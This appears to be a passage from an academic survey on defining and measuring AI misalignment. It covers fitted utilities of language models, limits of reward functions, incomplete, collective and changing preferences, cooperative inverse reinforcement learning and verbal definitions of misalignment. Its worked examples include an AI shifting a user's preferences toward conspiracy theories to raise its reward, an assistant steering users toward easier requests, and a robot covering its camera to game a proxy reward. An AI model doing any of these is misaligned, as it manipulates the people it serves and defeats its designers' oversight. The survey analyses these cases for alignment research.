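A coherent ranking of outcomes could still have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task both with an outcome it ranked high and with one it ranked low, and a panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

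| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding a harmful cause against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. The other rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could notice. The models also reacted to what the sponsor would fund when the cause was harmful. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities and believed the prompt would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. These utilities are therefore not the agent's utility function in the sense that Everitt and Hutter's measure requires.

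Fitted utilities do predict some behaviour, however. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fitted utilities may describe how a model judges outcomes when asked, rather than a goal it pursues in all its work.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers models' preferences from what they do in three games. In each game, players have to weigh their own payoff against other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The paper estimates a utility function over these four things together with a model of imperfect planning, which allows for discounting, considering only the next step, repeating the previous action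 and random lapses. Without the planning model, an agent that fails to think ahead could look selfish.

Abels and colleagues had measured the models' preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics, but these preferences did not consistently predict how the models played. Models of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others, whereas a function that merely restated the moves in one game would have none. The triviality argument makes this kind of evidence necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann's results still apply, because assuming a different list of planning errors could yield different preferences from the same moves.

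Abels and colleagues also used prompts to give each model 24 personas with different priorities. The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, although the match varied between models and games. This makes it harder to say whose preferences they are. If a prompt can change the utility function that best explains a model's choices, then a measure of that model's misalignment has to specify the prompt as well.

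## Whether the designer has a true utility function

Measuring misalignment also requires the designer's utility function, and people can be as hard to describe with a utility function as language models are. Everitt and Hutter assume that the designer has one. In their model, a person, organisation or country builds the agent to help satisfy the designer's preferences, and the designer's true utility function gives a fixed score to every possible course of the world.

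Everitt and Hutter do not assume that designers can write down their own utility function. Designers do not fully know their own preferences, and moral philosophers have not agreed on what people want or should want. Designers also cannot turn everything they know into a program, because programs have bugs, and computing power and programming time are limited. Everitt and Hutter cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a future in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the universe ends. This future would score very highly under a goal that counted only happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth.

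For these reasons, a designer's true utility function would be hard to copy into a machine. A more basic worry is that the designer may not have one.

### Goals that rewards cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that scores single steps. One of their counterexamples has the following structure. The office robot visits room A and then room B, and can mop or vacuum in each. The designer wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, and doesn't care which is which. But whatever the four rewards are,

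(mop A + vacuum B) + (vacuum A + mop B) = (mop A + mop B) + (vacuum A + vacuum B)

The left side is the sum of the totals for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could not express some tasks, and the share of such tasks was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or show that there is none. But even if a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single function that works in all of them.

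A utility function over whole histories can express the two-room task by assigning 1 to every history in which the robot mops one room and vacuums the other. The objection therefore applies to reward functions but not to Everitt and Hutter's definition.

Other goals cannot be expressed by either kind of function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a 2024 paper, gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected reward of playing this way is the average of the expected rewards of always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors, so it cannot be higher than all three. Therefore, no reward function makes random play the only best policy. The same argument applies to utility functions over histories, because expected utility is also an average.

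Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when per-step rewards can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, a utility function u over histories exists, and we can define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. That reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. For it to depend only on the current step, the preferences must meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference:

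u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t is any first step, A and B are two possible continuations, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t. The first step can shrink or remove the difference between the two continuations, but cannot reverse it. The two-room task breaks this condition, because vacuuming room B is better than mopping it if the robot mopped room A, and worse if it vacuumed room A. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient, and have a computer-checked version of the proof. The result also holds when the preferences belong to the designer instead of the agent, as long as the reward is based on what the designer observes.

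Sensible goals can also violate the four older conditions, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals that limit an average. In an example with invented numbers, a taxi company wants to save its passengers as much time as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. The fast route saves 10 minutes and uses 12 units, and the slow route saves 4 minutes and uses 8, so the company prefers the slow route. A cancelled trip saves no time and uses no energy, so if half of all trips are cancelled, the fast route averages 5 minutes and 6 units, and the slow route 2 minutes and 4 units. The company now prefers the fast route. Mixing both options with the same third prospect has reversed its preference, which independence forbids, so the company has a clear goal but no utility function. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per unit of energy would give it a utility function,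 but would also change its goal.

### Values that people cannot weigh against each other

Completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two lotteries, may fail even more often. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but it may not. A utility function cannot represent this gap, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

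The usual defence of completeness is that other people could exploit anyone with incomplete preferences. Someone who cannot compare A with B might swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that such a person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they already turned down. If so, incomplete preferences need not be irrational, and a utility function describes them only approximately.

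One way to model a gap in the designer's preferences is to use several utility functions, and to count one outcome as better than another only if all of them rank it higher. Suppose the office robot's designer most wants a clean room, but cannot weigh security against the privacy of the staff, and so cannot say whether covering the camera is better or worse than doing nothing. The utilities of doing nothing, cleaning and covering might then be 0, 1 and −1, or −1, 1 and 0. If the robot covers the camera to earn the proxy reward, Everitt and Hutter's measure with equal odds gives 2.45 for the first set of utilities and 1.22 for the second. Neither number is more correct, because the designer has not decided whether covering the camera is better or worse than doing nothing.

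### Several people with conflicting aims

Everitt and Hutter allow the designer to be a country or an organisation, but a group has no utility function until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' preferences. Majority voting may not produce one. Suppose three partners in a firm decide how the robot should spend its evening:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
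| Ana | Mop | Vacuum | Dust |
| Ben | Vacuum | Dust | Mop |
| Cleo | Dust | Mop | Vacuum |

Two of the three partners prefer mopping to vacuuming, two prefer vacuuming to dusting, and two prefer dusting to mopping, so the firm's preferences by majority vote are circular even though each partner's are not. Adding up the partners' utilities avoids this, but it requires putting them on a common scale, which can only be chosen by convention. Even with an agreed scale, reasonable rules for combining utilities can conflict. If one plan is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and another is worth 4 to each, the first has the higher total but the second gives the worse-off person more.

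LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes this difficulty central to the definition of misalignment. Misalignment can arise whenever people delegate a task to an AI system and either its objective function differs from their true objective or one side knows things the other does not. These people include developers, companies and anyone the system affects, so a system can be transparent and do exactly what its developer wants, yet be misaligned with others. LaCroix's example is software that predicts crime from biased arrest records, where the communities it affects most have the least chance to correct it. He concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and that answering this takes governance as well as engineering.

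The difference measure can still be useful if one calculates it separately for each person, using that person's utility function as the true one. The results would show who disagrees with the agent and by how much, though someone would still have to decide whose disagreement matters most.

### Preferences that change

A single person's preferences can conflict over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

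The problem is worse if the system can change what people want. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under both sets of preferences.

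They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving people's preferences, and can still reward bad influence |
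| The person's at each moment, but the AI must not affect how preferences develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person's | Someone has to choose it |
| All versions the person could have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

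Systems that recommend content to maximise clicks roughly follow the first rule. Chatbot training in which people rate finished answers is closer to the second.

Even the third rule, which ignores all later preferences, can reward an assistant for changing them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

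Most of these rules are utility functions over the course of events, including the person's state of mind. A true utility function may therefore still exist when preferences change, but someone has to choose one, and the person's own preferences may not settle the choice. Mathematics cannot settle it either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable, perhaps a course of therapy that a patient resents at first and later values.

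If we updated the true utility function whenever the designer's preferences changed, an agent could reduce its measured misalignment by changing those preferences. Everitt and Hutter's fixed function prevents this, but we would then keep measuring misalignment against the designer's original views even after the designer had changed their mind for good reasons.

### Preferences as the wrong standard

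Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. For example, someone may prefer one research paper to another because it is more novel. An observer who knows the preference but not the reason for it will struggle to predict how that person would judge an unfamiliar kind of paper. Expected utility theory also describes how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable, and a user's preferences may be cruel. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when developers try to allow for different values.

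Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should meet standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. They still consider learned reward functions suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

This proposal can still use a utility function, one that assigns 1 to every history in which an assistant meets the standards of its role and 0 to the rest. Everitt and Hutter's formula applies wherever the function comes from. But the function would no longer express what the designer happens to want, and "good assistant" is too vague to determine the function's values until people agree on what it requires.

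The proposal more directly challenges the formula's assumption that the agent has a utility function. Suppose an assistant earns a reward for each request it fulfils and maximises the total over all requests. It then has a reason to persuade its user to make easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that can rank ways of handling the same series of requests but has no preference between different series. It would work hard on each request without trying to influence the next. No single utility function represents such incomplete preferences, so the difference measure would be undefined for an agent that many designers would call well aligned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to build such agents at scale.

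### A true utility function that the machine does not know

Another response assumes that the designer has a true utility function but does not require them to write it down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on θ (theta), one or more numbers that the person knows and the robot does not. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them by watching the person. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want some itself.

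Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the person a reason to teach the robot, whereas the ordinary version assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Suppose a person wants paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

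If θ is 0.49, a person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

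Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that uncertainty about the true utility gives a robot an incentive to seek human supervision. This answers the objection that designers cannot fully express what they want, but only if the robot's set of candidate utility functions is good enough. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can keep making bad choices however long it watches the person.

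The game also assumes that θ never changes, that there is only one person, and that this person knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several people with competing aims only as a possible extension. Hadfield-Menell relaxes the assumption that the person knows θ in a version where the person is still learning which of several options is best. The person and the robot can then learn as well as possible if the person uses choices purely as signals, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot misinterprets the signals.

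If we take the shared reward as its utility function, such a robot would have no misalignment by construction under Everitt and Hutter's definition. If it made 90 staples for someone who wanted 50 of each, that would count as a mistaken belief about θ, which affects regret but not their measure of misalignment.

### Definitions without utility functions

Many writers define misalignment in words, without assuming that anyone has a utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares three such definitions:

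- Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective".
- Joe Carlsmith (2025) defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives.
- Leonard Dung (2024) calls a model misaligned unless its goals, values or objective function correspond to those its designers want it to have.

These definitions classify some robots differently. The last column gives Everitt and Hutter's measure for the original proxy and equal odds, where that applies.

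| Robot | Ngo and Bales | Carlsmith | Dung | Difference measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers its camera to earn the proxy reward | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | 2.45 |
| Wants to cover its camera but can't reach it, so it cleans | Misaligned | Not yet | Misaligned | 1.22 |
| Covers its camera in the false belief that this removes dirt | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | 0 |
| Wants to spy on staff, exactly as its designer intended | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | 0 |

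Ngo and Bales's definition applies even if the designer's wishes are incomplete or keep changing, and it is the only one of the three under which the spying robot is misaligned. But it doesn't specify whose "human perspective" counts, so people who disagree about surveillance will disagree about whether the robot is misaligned.

Carlsmith's definition starts from observable behaviour and excludes accidents caused by lack of skill. But applying it requires showing that the system's objectives caused the behaviour. The same behaviour can come from different combinations of goals and beliefs, so this requires other evidence, such as an inspection of the system's workings. The definition also does not cover a bad goal that has not yet affected behaviour.

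Dung's definition is the closest to Everitt and Hutter's, but it also covers systems that have goals or values without a utility function. It does not allow an exact comparison, because it includes no criterion for when two sets of values correspond. It still depends on what the designers want, which may be unclear if there are several designers or they change their minds.

None of the three has a scale. Thorstad notes that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, although nobody would fear it. He therefore suggests stronger notions of misalignment for arguments about catastrophe. In one, the system sees human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In another, it values some other goal so highly that achieving it could outweigh human disempowerment. Both depend on how strongly the system values one outcome compared with another,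 which is the information a utility function contains.
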